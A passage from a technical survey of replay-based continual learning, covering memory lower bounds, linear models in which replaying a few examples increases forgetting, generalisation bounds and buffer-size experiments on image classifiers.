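Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that replay should work better than regularisation, which replaces old data with a penalty on changing the weights. They reason that a buffer approximates the past data, and therefore also the region of weights that pass every task, whereas a penalty assumes a shape for that region that is usually wrong. They cite several comparisons in which replay or core sets did better than regularisation.

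The theorem describes what a learner needs to succeed on every series of tasks. It does not rank learners that fall short. A small buffer usually lacks perfect memory, and so does the penalty in elastic weight consolidation. But some penalties do have perfect memory. In linear regression, a quadratic penalty that includes the relationships between weights keeps the whole old loss, while a buffer that drops examples may not.

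In *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization*, Li, Wu and Braverman (2026) study a learner that trains on two linear regression tasks, with a penalty shaped by the curvature of the first task's loss. They prove a trade-off between the learner's statistical efficiency and the number of vectors that define the penalty. This means that regularisation, like replay, works better with more memory.

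A geometric argument supports replay. If a task's pass mark applies to each example separately, dropping an example only removes a constraint on the weights. A buffer that keeps only some of the examples may therefore allow weights that fail the old task, but it never rules out weights that pass. A penalty with the wrong shape can both allow weights that fail and rule out weights that pass.

Pooling the tasks causes a different problem, even when the buffer holds all the data. Suppose a learner estimates a single number. All the values in one task are 0, all those in the other are 2, and an estimate passes if its mean squared error is at most 2. Estimates from 0.59 to 1.41 pass both tasks, but any estimate from 0 to 2 passes on the pooled data. That range includes 0, whose squared error on the second task is 4, twice the limit. Knoblauch and colleagues say that replay works well only if the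 range that passes both tasks is similar to the range that passes on the pooled data. Here, training until the pooled error reaches its minimum would give an estimate of 1, which passes both tasks.

The preference for replay has empirical support. Jung and colleagues wrote in 2025 that weight regularisation saves memory but often performs worse than replay.

### A lower bound in bits

Perfect memory describes what a learner must keep, but not how many bits that takes. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, derive a number. Their learner faces k tasks, each with its own source of examples labelled 0 or 1. A single classifier from a known family gets every task exactly right. The learner can draw as many examples as it likes during a task, but it carries only a fixed number of bits to the next one:

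M_i = A(M_{i−1}, S_i)

M_i is the memory after task i, and S_i is the set of examples drawn during task i. After the last task, the learner must use its memory to produce a classifier that, with 99% probability, misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the examples from each task. This classifier need not belong to the original family, so the result also applies to neural networks.

The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Chen and colleagues prove that, for some family whose VC dimension is proportional to d, every learner needs at least a constant times kdb/ε bits of memory, where b is the number of bits needed to write down one input.

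Storing a single classifier from the family takes only about db bits. With ten tasks and ε = 0.01, the bound is therefore about 1,000 times the size of the classifier the learner is looking for, up to a constant factor. A learner needs about d/ε examples to learn one task, so the bound is roughly the space needed to store a training set for every task. For the hardest families, then, no method can use much less memory than one that stores enough data to relearn every task.

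A simplified version of the proof shows why the learner needs memory. There are k blocks, each with d rows of cells, and one cell in every row is marked. Task i contains the marked cells in block i, all with label 1. A classifier that always answers 1 makes no mistakes on these tasks, so the learner can do them without remembering which cells were marked. The final task contains about half of the unmarked cells in each row of one block, with label 0. To pass both this task and the earlier one on the same block, the learner must tell that block's marked cells from the others. It could not have known which block would come up, so it must have kept some information about all k × d marked cells. It could instead remember which cells had label 0, but the rows are long enough that this would take just as much memory.

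Chen and colleagues prove this by splitting the learner into three people. Alice has the early tasks and sends a message to Bob, who has the last task. Bob then sends a message to Charlie, who must label a test example using only that message. The length of the messages represents the size of the memory. With only Alice and Bob, the proof would fail, because Alice could send one classifier that fits her tasks and Bob could combine it with all his own data. Adding Charlie requires the final classifier to fit in memory too.

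The bound applies to a family of problems constructed to prove it. Other problems, such as linear regression, are much easier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case bounds do not always predict how hard a problem is in practice, especially in machine learning. They also point out that the earlier bound by Knoblauch and colleagues is only of order db, which does not grow with the number of tasks, and that it covers only learners whose output must belong to the original family.

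### Revisiting tasks reduces the memory needed

The memory requirement falls sharply if the learner can go through the whole series of tasks several times. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that makes c passes and needs about (k/ε)^(2/c) · db bits, times factors that grow more slowly. If k/ε is 1,000, the first factor is 1,000 with two passes, about 32 with four and about 4 with ten. With 28 or more passes, the memory is close to what one classifier needs.

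The algorithm is a form of boosting. In each pass, it trains a moderately accurate classifier on a small sample that favours the examples earlier classifiers got wrong. It then outputs a majority vote of these classifiers. It avoids storing a large training set by drawing fresh examples from each task and using the classifiers it already has to decide which to keep. The vote is essential, because a learner that must output a single classifier from the original family still needs roughly kdb/(c³ε) bits after c passes.

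Chen and colleagues suggest that this result supports replay. It applies only loosely, because each pass gives the learner unlimited new examples from every old task, as when a self-driving car returns to the same roads. A replay buffer holds only a fixed set of examples, which count as memory in this model. The result applies more closely to replay when the old data are stored on disk and only the learner's working memory is limited.

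### An ideal learner and a guarantee for replay

Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, avoid the question of whether the regions overlap by assuming that they do. All tasks share at least one weight setting that minimises every task's loss. Their learner keeps the whole set K_t of settings that are optimal for every task so far, and each new task narrows it:

K_t = the settings in K_{t−1} that minimise the loss on task t

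If the tasks share a solution, this learner never forgets, and K_t is also the set of solutions that joint training would find. Peng and colleagues call the learner ideal because nobody can yet compute K_t for a deep network, even when a shared solution exists.

In linear regression, K_t is easy to store as one solution and a list of the directions in which the weights can move without changing any past answer. New tasks can only remove directions from this list, so the storage never grows. If the past data vary in only a few directions, storing those directions instead takes less space.

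When tasks conflict, the ideal learner keeps solving the old task even if that prevents it from learning the new one. Suppose task A requires w₁ + w₂ = 2, and a new task requires the answer 0 for the same input, so w₁ + w₂ = 0. The solutions to the two tasks lie on parallel lines, and the learner stays on the first line without learning the new task. Joint training with equal weights would give w₁ + w₂ = 1.

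Peng and colleagues also prove a guarantee for replay, in which the learner minimises the average loss on the new task plus, for each old task t, the average loss on s_t stored examples. The proof assumes that the tasks' true expected losses share a minimiser, that the weights are bounded, and that the loss does not change too abruptly as the weights move. With high probability, the learner's total expected loss over all tasks then exceeds the best possible total by at most a sum of error terms, one per task. For an old task, the term shrinks roughly as √(n log n / s_t), where n is the number of weights, so storing four times as many examples roughly halves it.

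The guarantee is too weak to explain the success of small buffers. For a network with a million weights, n log n is about 14 million, and s_t would have to be much larger than that for every task. The bound also covers only the total loss, so the excess loss on one task could be as large as the error allowed for all tasks combined. Peng and colleagues prove a stronger result, with a separate limit for each task, for a learner that must keep every old loss close to its minimum.

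The guarantee doesn't depend on which examples the buffer holds, as long as the learner chooses them without looking at their content. This fits reports that careful selection does not necessarily beat random choice, but the bound is so loose that careful selection could easily have a real advantage that the bound doesn't show.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) bounds the gap between training and test error by how much information the trained weights carry about the buffer and the new data. The bound shrinks as the square root of 1/(buffer size + new examples). It does not depend directly on the number of weights, but it loosens when a network memorises its buffer, because the weights then carry a lot of information about it.

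### Bounds from 2026

The most general limit comes from a counting argument. A state of m bits has 2^m possible values, so it cannot exactly record more than m independent yes-or-no facts. *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* (2026) lists exact recall of unlimited independent information as one of the guarantees that no learner with bounded memory can give on every stream.

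*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) presents an "impossibility triangle", in which a learner cannot combine zero forgetting, updates that use only its last weights and the new data, and a finite number of parameters. Replay avoids this limit because its updates also use old data. The result does not hold for all problems, since a linear regression learner that keeps a fixed-size summary meets all three conditions, apart from rounding errors. It applies when tasks keep bringing new information that the parameters have no room for.

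Mirhosseini asks how many tasks can share a solution. The model places all weight settings on a high-dimensional sphere, where the settings acceptable for each task form a ball around its best setting. The ball's radius, as an angle, is √(2η/λ), where η is the tolerated increase in loss per dimension and λ is the curvature of the loss. Flatter minima therefore have larger balls, which can overlap with those of more tasks. For tasks grouped into related clusters, Mirhosseini derives an upper bound on the number for which a common solution almost certainly exists as the dimension grows.

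In a simplified case, each task's best weights are a point on a sphere, and the weights that solve the task form a ball around it. In high dimensions, the best weights for unrelated tasks lie almost at right angles to each other. The point closest to all T of them lies at an angle of arccos(1/√T) from each, which is 45° for two tasks, 60° for four and about 84° for 100. So the more tasks there are, the larger the balls must be to share a point. If they are too small to meet, replaying every past example cannot prevent forgetting, because no weights solve all the tasks. A real network is not a sphere with equal curvature in every direction, so these figures are only illustrations.

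*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) studies agents that compress their past into K memory states and then choose actions. An agent can merge two past situations without loss if the same action is best in both. Deciding whether K states are enough to stay within a given error is NP-complete, so the paper's method starts with a coarse memory and splits a state only when the data show that two situations in it need different actions.

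These limits loosen when tasks are related, because the learner has to prepare for fewer possible futures. In *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of continual learning must model how tasks depend on one another.

### What the proofs say about the update condition

The recursions in Knoblauch et al. and Chen et al. both satisfy the update condition by definition, so replay cannot work by restoring it here either. Replay puts past examples into I_t or M_i, where they take up space.

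The condition also holds throughout the multi-pass algorithm. Revisiting tasks helps because the learner receives old data again as input and does not have to store them in its state. In a single pass, the state must hold everything the learner will need later, and for the families that Chen and colleagues constructed, that takes about as much memory as storing a training set for every task.

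## Solvable models that show when replay helps and when it harms

The worst-case proofs limit what any learner can do with a given amount of memory, but they don't determine how much a particular learner forgets with a particular buffer. We can calculate that exactly for linear regression with more weights than examples. Even in this simple model, replaying one example can remove all forgetting or make it four times worse.

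### Training as projection

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study a linear model that learns a series of regression tasks. Each task has fewer independent examples than the model has weights, so many weight settings fit it perfectly. The data contain no noise, and at least one setting w* fits every task. The model trains on each task by gradient descent until its error on that task is zero, then moves to the next without storing any old data.

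If a task has a single example x with answer y, training ends at

w ← w + (y − x·w) x / |x|²

Gradient descent on one example can only move the weights along its input x, so it stops at the nearest weights that give the correct prediction. With several examples, it stops at the nearest weights that fit them all.

Let e = w − w* be the error that remains in the weights. A task's free directions are those in which the weights can move without changing any of its predictions. Training on the task removes every part of e that its examples can detect and leaves the rest:

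e ← Pe

P is the projection onto a task's free directions, and learning several tasks in a row applies one such projection after another. Forgetting is the average squared error on the examples of earlier tasks.

A projection never lengthens a vector, so training on a task never moves the weights further from w*. The learner can still forget an old task, because the projected error may no longer be orthogonal to that task's examples.

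Suppose a network has two weights, starting at (0, 0). Task A has input (1, 0) with answer 1, and training on it gives the weights (1, 0). Task B has input (1, 1) with answer 2. The network predicts 1 for B, so the update adds half of (1, 1) and the weights become (1.5, 0.5). The prediction for A is now 1.5, and its squared error is 0.25.

The weights (1, 1) solve both tasks. The initial weights differ from this solution by (−1, −1). Training on task A changes the difference to (0, −1), and then training on task B changes it to (0.5, −0.5). The distance to the solution falls from 1.41 to 1 to 0.71, but training on task B raises the error on task A from 0 to 0.25.

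If the learner replays A's example while it learns B, the two examples together determine both parameters, so training ends at (1, 1) with no error on either task.

Revisiting whole tasks also reduces forgetting. If the learner alternates between A and B without a buffer, the squared error on A after each visit to B is a quarter of what it was after the previous visit. Evron and colleagues prove more generally that when a learner cycles through T tasks for k steps in d dimensions, forgetting is at most T² times the smaller of 1/√k and d/k. If the order is random, forgetting is at most d/k on average, however many tasks there are. These bounds hold even when the weights approach w* arbitrarily slowly. Evron and colleagues also construct series of tasks without repetition on which forgetting is close to the maximum possible.

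Forgetting also depends on the angle between the two tasks. If each task leaves one free direction, and these meet at an angle θ, forgetting is proportional to cos²θ · sin²θ, which is largest at 45°, the angle in the example above. At small angles, learning the second task barely changes the error left after the first, and that error doesn't affect predictions on the first task's examples. Near 90°, learning the second task removes almost all of that error.

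### One replayed example can make things worse

In practice, a buffer usually holds only a few examples from each task. *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) studies this case in the same noiseless setting and shows that replaying a few examples can cause more forgetting than replaying none.

One argument uses three examples, with x₁ and x₂ in the first task and only x₃ in the second. Examples x₁ and x₃ are at right angles, but x₂ overlaps with both. Learning x₃ alone therefore disturbs the prediction for x₂ but not for x₁. Replaying x₂ corrects its prediction but moves the weights along x₂, which introduces an error on x₁.

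The exchange can be a bad bargain. Take

- x₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- x₂ = (0.4, √0.8, 0.2)
- x₃ = (0, 1, 0)

and true weights w* = (0, −0.2, √0.8). The correct answers are 0 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and −0.2 for x₃. A learner that starts at zero weights already fits the first task, so training on it changes nothing.

Learning x₃ alone gives the weights (0, −0.2, 0). The prediction for x₁ is still 0, and the prediction for x₂ is −0.179, so the summed squared error on the first task is 0.032. If the learner trains on x₃ and x₂ together, it must raise its prediction for x₂ by 0.179 without changing the second weight, which x₃ fixes at −0.2. The smallest change that does this gives the weights (0.358, −0.2, 0.179). The prediction for x₂ is now correct, but the prediction for x₁ is 0.358, so the summed squared error on the first task is 0.128.

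Replaying x₁ would have changed nothing, because its error was already zero. A learner that picked one of the two old examples at random would therefore have an average error of 0.080, two and a half times the error without replay. Replaying both examples gives the true weights and no error.

Replaying x₂ brought the weights closer to w*, as adding a training constraint must. The squared distance fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Before replay, though, nearly all the error in the weights lay in directions that barely affected predictions on the first task's examples. Replay turned the error that remained towards x₁.

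Joint training would follow the old gradient from both x₁ and x₂. The gradient of x₁ is zero at the start but grows as soon as the weights move along x₂. Replaying x₂ alone supplies the part of the old gradient that causes this movement and omits the part that would oppose it.

### The worst case and the average case

The harm grows with the number of tasks if many of them share the example whose prediction replay worsens. Suppose that x₁ appears in each of 100 tasks, x₂ appears only in the last of them, and x₃ arrives as task 101. Without replay, one task out of 100 has an error, and the average error is 0.00032. Replaying x₂ corrects the prediction for x₂ but gives each of the 100 tasks an error of 0.128, including the one that contains x₂.

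Mahdaviyeh and colleagues' worst-case theorem uses the same idea. For any number of tasks T, there is a series of tasks and a stored example for which forgetting shrinks as 1/T without replay but stays constant with replay. Here, forgetting without replay is 3a²/(28(T − 1)), where a is the size of the relevant error before the last task. Their proof gives 9a²/196 with replay, but it squares one factor twice. The correct value is 3a²/14, which is larger, so the theorem still holds, and replay multiplies forgetting by 2(T − 1).

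In that theorem, an adversary picks the stored example. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues show in their average-case theorem that replay can still increase forgetting when both the training and replayed examples are drawn at random and forgetting is measured on new examples from the old task.

In the three-dimensional version, the first task's examples come from a plane, so the task leaves one free direction. The second task's examples lie along one line, so it leaves a free plane. The first task's free direction lies almost inside that plane, at an angle whose sine is ε. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues use ε = 1/√63, an angle of about 7°. Without replay, training on the second task hardly changes the error left after the first.

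Replaying one random example from the first task reduces the free plane to a single line. That line usually makes a wider angle with the first task's free direction than the plane did, closer to the 45° at which forgetting peaks.

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove that replaying one example raises expected forgetting by a factor of at least 1.4, and the exact factor is larger. Replay multiplies forgetting by (1 + r²)/(1 + ε²r²)², where r is the ratio of the replayed example's two random coordinates in the first task's plane. Because r is the ratio of two independent normal variables, it follows a Cauchy distribution, and averaging the factor over that distribution gives 1/(2ε), which is 3.97 for this ε. About 99% of possible replayed examples increase forgetting. The other 1% point almost exactly in the direction that the second task disturbs, and replaying the median example in this group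 cuts forgetting to about a quarter. Replaying any two linearly independent examples eliminates it.

The general theorem shows that in higher dimensions, for every true weight vector, there is a pair of tasks for which replaying m random examples increases expected forgetting. It requires that the dimension d is large enough, that m is below about d/15, and that d is not exponentially larger than m. With 1,501 dimensions, these conditions allow any m from 10 to 99. The proof guarantees an increase of well under 1%, but its estimates are crude. When the tasks' free directions nearly coincide, the relative increase is roughly m/(d − m), or about 7% for 99 replayed examples in 1,501 dimensions.

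In that construction, replaying more examples steadily increases forgetting until the buffer nearly covers the first task, when forgetting falls to zero. A practitioner who tested buffers of 10, 50 and 100 examples would see forgetting rise each time and might conclude that replay does not work, although a complete buffer would remove all forgetting.

### When replay is safe

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues give two conditions under which replay cannot make forgetting worse. The simpler one is that the learner forgets nothing without replay. The replayed examples then have zero error and zero gradient, so training on them changes nothing.

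The other condition is that the smallest angle between the two tasks' free directions is at least 45°. Replaying any number of examples then cannot increase forgetting, averaged over random true weights. For each pair of matching directions, forgetting is proportional to c − c², where c is the squared cosine of the angle between them. Replay can only remove free directions, which can only lower the values of c. At angles of 45° or more, c is at most ½, and lowering it reduces forgetting. If c starts above ½, lowering it increases forgetting until c reaches ½. In the three-example case, replay widened the angle from about 13° to 29°, a range in which forgetting increases.

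Replay is therefore riskiest when the tasks look most compatible and the learner would have forgotten little without it. In these examples, replay increases forgetting by a large proportion, but from a low baseline.

The harm also depends on old inputs that favour some directions over others. If inputs are equally likely to point in every direction, the expected squared error on a new input is proportional to the squared distance between w and w*. In a noiseless problem with one shared solution, each replayed example adds a constraint that can't increase that distance, so replay never hurts on average. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues cite a result consistent with this from Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami (2024). For tasks with such inputs and the same true weights, forgetting falls steadily as the number of replayed examples grows.

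Photographs, text and most other real data vary much more in some directions than in others, so the exchange between examples cannot be ruled out in practice. But the linear model assumes that features never change, training continues until the error is exactly zero, and the data have no noise.

### Neural networks and handwritten digits

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues first tested their constructions on networks with one hidden layer. In both three and 50 dimensions, replaying a small number of examples increased forgetting and replaying a larger number reduced it, for the linear model and the network alike. These results are averages over 150 runs in three dimensions and 60 runs in 50 dimensions. A narrower network, with 200 hidden units instead of 6,400, showed the same pattern. Replay can therefore increase forgetting in a nonlinear model too, although these tasks were built to cause that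 harm.

The next tests used the MNIST digits and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The network learned to classify upright digits, then the same digits rotated. Accuracy on the upright digits fell by roughly 35 to 38 percentage points when the second task used a 45° rotation, and by 74 to 78 points when it used a 90° rotation, whether or not the network replayed one image from the first task.

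The effect of replay depended on which image was replayed. At 45°, replaying a 4 reduced forgetting by about 3%, while replaying a 5 made no clear difference on average. In many of the 80 runs with a 5, the network forgot more than it did without replay. The change in forgetting was statistically significant only for the digits 1, 4 and 8 at 45°, and for every digit except 4 and 5 at 90°.

In the last experiment, the network learned to separate two pairs of digits, one pair after the other. When it learned 0 against 1 and then 6 against 7, replay always helped. When it learned 0 against 6 and then 1 against 7, replaying only a few stored images increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. The increase with two images was statistically significant over 80 runs, but the effect was small, since forgetting stayed below about 8 points in every case. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues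 suggest that 0 and 6 look alike, so telling them apart is sensitive to which images are in the buffer.

The digit experiments may involve a different mechanism from the theorems. The training procedure gave the replayed images the same total weight as a batch of 32 new ones. When the buffer held only one or two images, each one had a very large weight at every step, and the network could have overfitted to them. In the linear model, this weighting makes no difference, because training continues until every error is zero. Varying the weight of the replayed images would help distinguish the two explanations.

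Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also point to a parallel in human memory. Psychologists have found since the 1990s that when people practise recalling some items from a category, they become more likely to forget the others.

### Forgetting when the buffer holds everything

Complete replay removes all forgetting in the models above because the problems have no noise and one solution fits every task. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, study complete replay on problems with noise. For each new task, their learner continues from its current weights and trains on all the data from that task and every earlier one.

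Each task is to sort inputs into two classes. An input has two parts, a signal and random noise. The signal for task m is a fixed direction v_m multiplied by a strength α_m and by +1 or −1 according to the class. The noise carries no information about the class and is orthogonal to every task's signal. Tasks may be related, and A measures how closely the signal directions of two tasks agree. The network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit cubes its input.

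The network can fit its training data in two ways. It can learn the signal, which works on new inputs, or memorise the noise in each training example, which doesn't. A unit's alignment with the signal of task k grows at each step in proportion to

Σ_p α_p³ · A_{p,k} · (its alignment with the signal of task p)²

The sum runs over all the tasks in the buffer. Because of the cube, doubling a task's signal strength makes its contribution eight times larger. Because of the square, alignment grows faster the stronger it already is, so an early lead matters. Memorised noise grows by a similar rule, and both grow more slowly once the network classifies the examples confidently.

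Ding and colleagues derive several outcomes from this competition:

- If the combined signal is too weak, the network classifies new examples of task k at about chance, both just after learning the task and later.
- A network that failed on task k at first can recover when later tasks have signals that agree with it.
- A network that learned task k well can fall back to chance after later tasks, even though it still trains on all of task k's data.

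In the last case, the stored examples no longer protect performance on their task, because the network can fit them by memorising their noise and still fail on new examples. Later tasks with unrelated signals do not support task k, and they add more noise for the network to memorise.

The theorem's conditions for forgetting and retention overlap. The combined signal must exceed one threshold for the network to retain the task and fall below another for it to forget. The retention threshold is much lower, roughly the forgetting threshold multiplied by the scale of the network's initial weights, which is tiny in this setting. Any signal between the two thresholds satisfies both conditions. The theorem shows only that suitable training times exist, so it is safer to read it as a proof that both outcomes are possible.

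The analysis also implies that tasks with strong signals should come early, because they build up alignment that related, weaker tasks can use. In simulations with three tasks in 1,000 dimensions, putting the strongest task first made little difference when the signals were nearly unrelated (A = 0.1), helped the weaker tasks at A = 0.3, and helped them more at A = 0.7. In another simulation, with 100 examples per task, weak signals and almost unrelated tasks, the network learned the first task and then forgot it despite complete replay.

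Ding and colleagues then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pairs of tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Complete replay maintained performance on a first task of recognising bicycles, whether the second task was recognising motorcycles or orchids, so the forgetting that the theorem allows did not appear. Accuracy on bicycles was better preserved with motorcycles, which look more like bicycles than orchids do.

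One experiment on training order compared two networks that both trained last on noisy pictures of pears. The first network had started with clean pictures of apples and reached about 66% on the pears, while the second had started with noisy pictures of apples and reached about 59%. This doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the first network had better data. A direct test would train on the same clean apples and noisy pears in both orders.

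The setting favours memorisation because each task has very few examples compared with the dimension. Joint training from scratch would face the same competition between signal and noise, so part of the failure is poor generalisation from scarce, noisy data. The theory does not compare complete replay with joint training from scratch, a comparison that would show how much of the forgetting comes from learning the tasks in sequence.

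### Mixing old data in, or returning to it afterwards

A learner can mix old and new examples in each batch, or finish the new task first and then go back to the old examples. The two worked examples show that either choice can be better. Each table entry gives the squared error on the old task, followed by that on the new one.

| Problem | No replay | Old example mixed in | Old example revisited afterwards |
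|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights, tasks A and B | 0.25 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.25 |
| Three examples, replaying x₂ | 0.032 and 0 | 0.128 and 0 | 0.005 and 0.026 |

In the two-weight problem, revisiting A reduces the error on A but increases the error on B. In the three-example problem, revisiting x₂ cuts the old error to about a sixth, but the learner forgets most of what it had learned about x₃. Revisiting gives the lowest total error, though it is only slightly below the total without replay.

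Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, compare mixing old data with new data and revisiting old data after training on the new data. They use a linear model whose tasks may have different true weights, and derive exact formulas for forgetting and for the average error over all tasks. Both formulas include the squared distance between the tasks' true weights, which measures how dissimilar the tasks are. Mixing is better when tasks are similar, and revisiting is better when they are dissimilar.

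Projections partly explain this. If all tasks share the same true weights and there is no noise, mixing ends at least as close to those weights as a single revisit does. Fitting all the examples at once leaves only the weight error that doesn't affect the predictions on any of them, and revisiting leaves at least that much.

When tasks disagree, mixing old and new examples can cause more forgetting than no replay, even if the learner fits the stored example perfectly. Suppose task A's true weights are (1, 0) and task B's are (−1, 0). The learner sees one example of each, input (1, 0) with answer 1 for A and input (0.8, 0.6) with answer −0.8 for B. The only weights that fit both examples are (1, −2.67). They are far from both tasks' true weights, at a squared distance of 7.1 from A's, because the inputs are similar and the learner has to use the second weight to explain the disagreement. Training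 on B alone after A gives (−0.28, −0.96), at a squared distance of 2.6 from A's true weights. Revisiting A's example after that gives (1, −0.96), at 0.9.

Deng and colleagues combine the two methods by mixing in data from old tasks that resemble the current one, then revisiting the other old tasks one at a time. In experiments with deep networks on real data, this hybrid did better than mixing alone, and its advantage was larger when tasks were less similar.

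Their theory assumes that the learner has never trained on the examples in the buffer. Real buffers hold examples that the network has already fitted, so a stored example gives it less information than a new one would. The inputs in their model also have no preferred direction, so they lack the kind of structure that made replay harmful in Mahdaviyeh and colleagues' examples.

### Bounds on the gap between training and test error

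Exact formulas exist only for simple models, whereas bounds on the gap between training and test error also cover neural networks. The earlier bound from *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* has the form

|gap| ≤ √( 2σ² · I / (b + n) )

Here b is the number of stored examples, n is the number of new ones, and σ measures how much the loss varies. The mutual information I measures how much information the final weights contain about the training data.

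A larger buffer increases both I and the bound's denominator. The paper proves that I grows fast enough for the smallest buffer to give the tightest bound, and argues that replaying a few well-chosen examples is better than replaying everything. This doesn't follow, because the gap between the error on stored examples and the error on new ones can be small when both errors are large. A network that has forgotten a task and fails equally badly on both has no gap.

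The bound also relies on the claim that the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss over all tasks, which is true only if the buffer holds all the old data. With five tasks of 1,000 examples each and a buffer of 400, the new task makes up 71% of the training loss, although it is only one task in five. Suppose a fixed classifier is always right on the newest of five tasks and wrong half the time on the other four. Its weights don't depend on the data, so I is zero and the bound gives a gap of zero. But its average error over the five tasks is 40%, while its training error with a tiny buffer is close to 0%. The bound therefore limits the gap only when tasks are weighted as they are in the training data, and doesn't account for the imbalance that replay is meant to correct.

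Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift and Dependence*, avoid this problem by giving every task equal weight in the loss. With m stored examples for each of T − 1 old tasks and n examples of the new one, part of their bound depends on an effective sample size. For the average loss over all tasks, it works out as

T² / ((T − 1)/m + 1/n)

With ten equally weighted tasks, 200 stored examples for each old task and 5,000 for the new one, the effective sample size is about 2,200, although the learner has 6,800 examples. Unlimited new data would raise it only to 2,222, because the few stored examples from the old tasks limit it. A substantial increase requires a larger buffer.

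Gong and colleagues warn that this part of the bound does not measure forgetting, which they account for partly in a separate term called drift. Drift occurs when the network's internal features adapt to the particular examples in the buffer. The network then represents those examples differently from new examples of the same task, even though the raw examples are still a fair sample. More training does not generally remove this drift.

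Gong and colleagues tested how the gap depends on buffer size in a linear model for which they could compute the true error. If the gap shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the buffer size, a plot of its logarithm against log m should have a slope of −0.5. The measured slope was −0.443, with a 95% interval from −0.498 to −0.391. As the number of tasks T rose from 2 to 16, the average gap per task rose from 0.0045 to 0.0156, whereas the change in effective sample size alone would have lowered it. They attribute the discrepancy to drift and to information that builds up in the weights over successive tasks.

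Their analysis also leads back to the dot product of the old and new gradients. They measured how well the two gradients align, giving less weight to noisy directions, and compared this with the accuracy lost on each old task. On a version of CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the correlation under ordinary replay was −0.95 after they controlled for the tasks' position and age, so better alignment went with less forgetting. On a larger image collection it was −0.80. For iCaRL, a replay method that also trains the network to match its own earlier outputs, the correlations were close to zero (0.08 and 0.13).

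## Experiments on image classifiers

Experiments on image classifiers capture how a network's features change as it learns, which the linear models leave out. Small buffers help far more in these experiments than the loose guarantees suggest, except in cases such as the MNIST digit pairs, where replaying a few images slightly increased forgetting. Experimenters can also vary the amount of stored data and the starting weights separately, which helps distinguish between explanations of why replay works.

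### From one stored image per class to all of them

Chaudhry and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2019. Their Split CIFAR benchmark divides the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes. They used three tasks for tuning and the other 17 for the test, in which the network saw each new image once. Without a replay buffer, its average accuracy across the 17 tasks at the end of training was 40.6%. A buffer filled by reservoir sampling raised this to 53.1% with an average of one image per class, 65.5% with five, and 68.5% with 13. Joint training scored 68.3%, so a buffer holding less than 3% of the data matched it.

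Each task had its own output head, which made this easier because the network chose among only five classes at a time and could not confuse old classes with new ones.

Chaudhry and colleagues also tested A-GEM, which uses the same kind of buffer only as a constraint. If the new gradient points against the average gradient of the stored examples, A-GEM removes the conflicting part, but it never trains on those examples. With 13 images per class it scored 63.1%, about five points below replay. A-GEM only limits interference with the old loss, while replay also takes steps that lower it, so the comparison supports the view that replay works by supplying the old gradient.

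Recent results cover the whole range of buffer sizes. In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and used a single output head, so the network had to choose among all the classes it had seen. They compared replay with retraining a network from scratch.

| Stored images per class | Share of past data | Replay | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
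| 0 | 0% | 26.1% | |
| 20 | 4% | 48.6% | 46.2% |
| 100 | 20% | 66.1% | 64.7% |
| 200 | 40% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 300 | 60% | 73.3% | 76.0% |
| 400 | 80% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| 500 | 100% | 77.0% | |

The first 20 images per class add 22.5 points, and the last 100 add 1.3. The curve was similar on ImageNet-100, a larger set of photographs, rising from 50.5% with 20 images per class to 81.1% with 600 (46% of the past data).

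Cho and colleagues describe these scores as accuracy over all tasks after the last one, but the scores look more like averages over the ten stages of training. A network that recognised only the newest ten classes, with 89% accuracy, would score 89% after the first task, 44.5% after the second and 8.9% after the tenth. Its average over the ten stages would be 26%, the same as the result without a buffer. Accuracy after the last task is therefore probably lower than the scores in the table.

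Other experiments show a curve of the same shape. In *Neural Succession* (2026), forgetting fell as the buffer grew in all 20 task switches tested, and every switch met a 10% criterion with at most 325 stored examples (median 100). The first few examples helped most where the network forgot most without replay, partly because there was more to recover. On Split MNIST, *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) reports severe forgetting with buffers of 30 to 100 images and performance close to joint training with moderate buffers.

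The choice of images matters mainly when the buffer is small. *An Investigation of Replay-based Approaches for Continual Learning* (Bagus and Gepperth, 2021) also found this. When Cho and colleagues replaced their random selection with reservoir sampling, replay scored 0.7 points higher with 20 images per class and 0.1 points higher with 200. When they split the same data into 20 tasks instead of ten, replay scored 3.9 points lower with the smaller buffer and 0.7 points lower with the larger one.

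The last column of the table helps show where knowledge of the old classes is stored. With 20 images per class, retraining from scratch scored only 2.5 points less than replay, even though it didn't use the old weights. The stored images and new data were therefore enough to achieve most of replay's accuracy here. Accuracy on old tasks can't show whether a network remembers them or keeps relearning them from its buffer.

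### Why a memorised buffer still helps

A large network can easily memorise a few hundred images, so early researchers expected replay to overfit them. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this by first training a network to recognise MNIST digits and storing ten of the images, one of each digit. The network had 85% accuracy on this first task, but further training on the ten stored images alone reduced it to 40%. When the network instead trained on the stored images together with a second task of rotated digits, it memorised the stored images but did better on the first task than a network trained only on the rotated digits.

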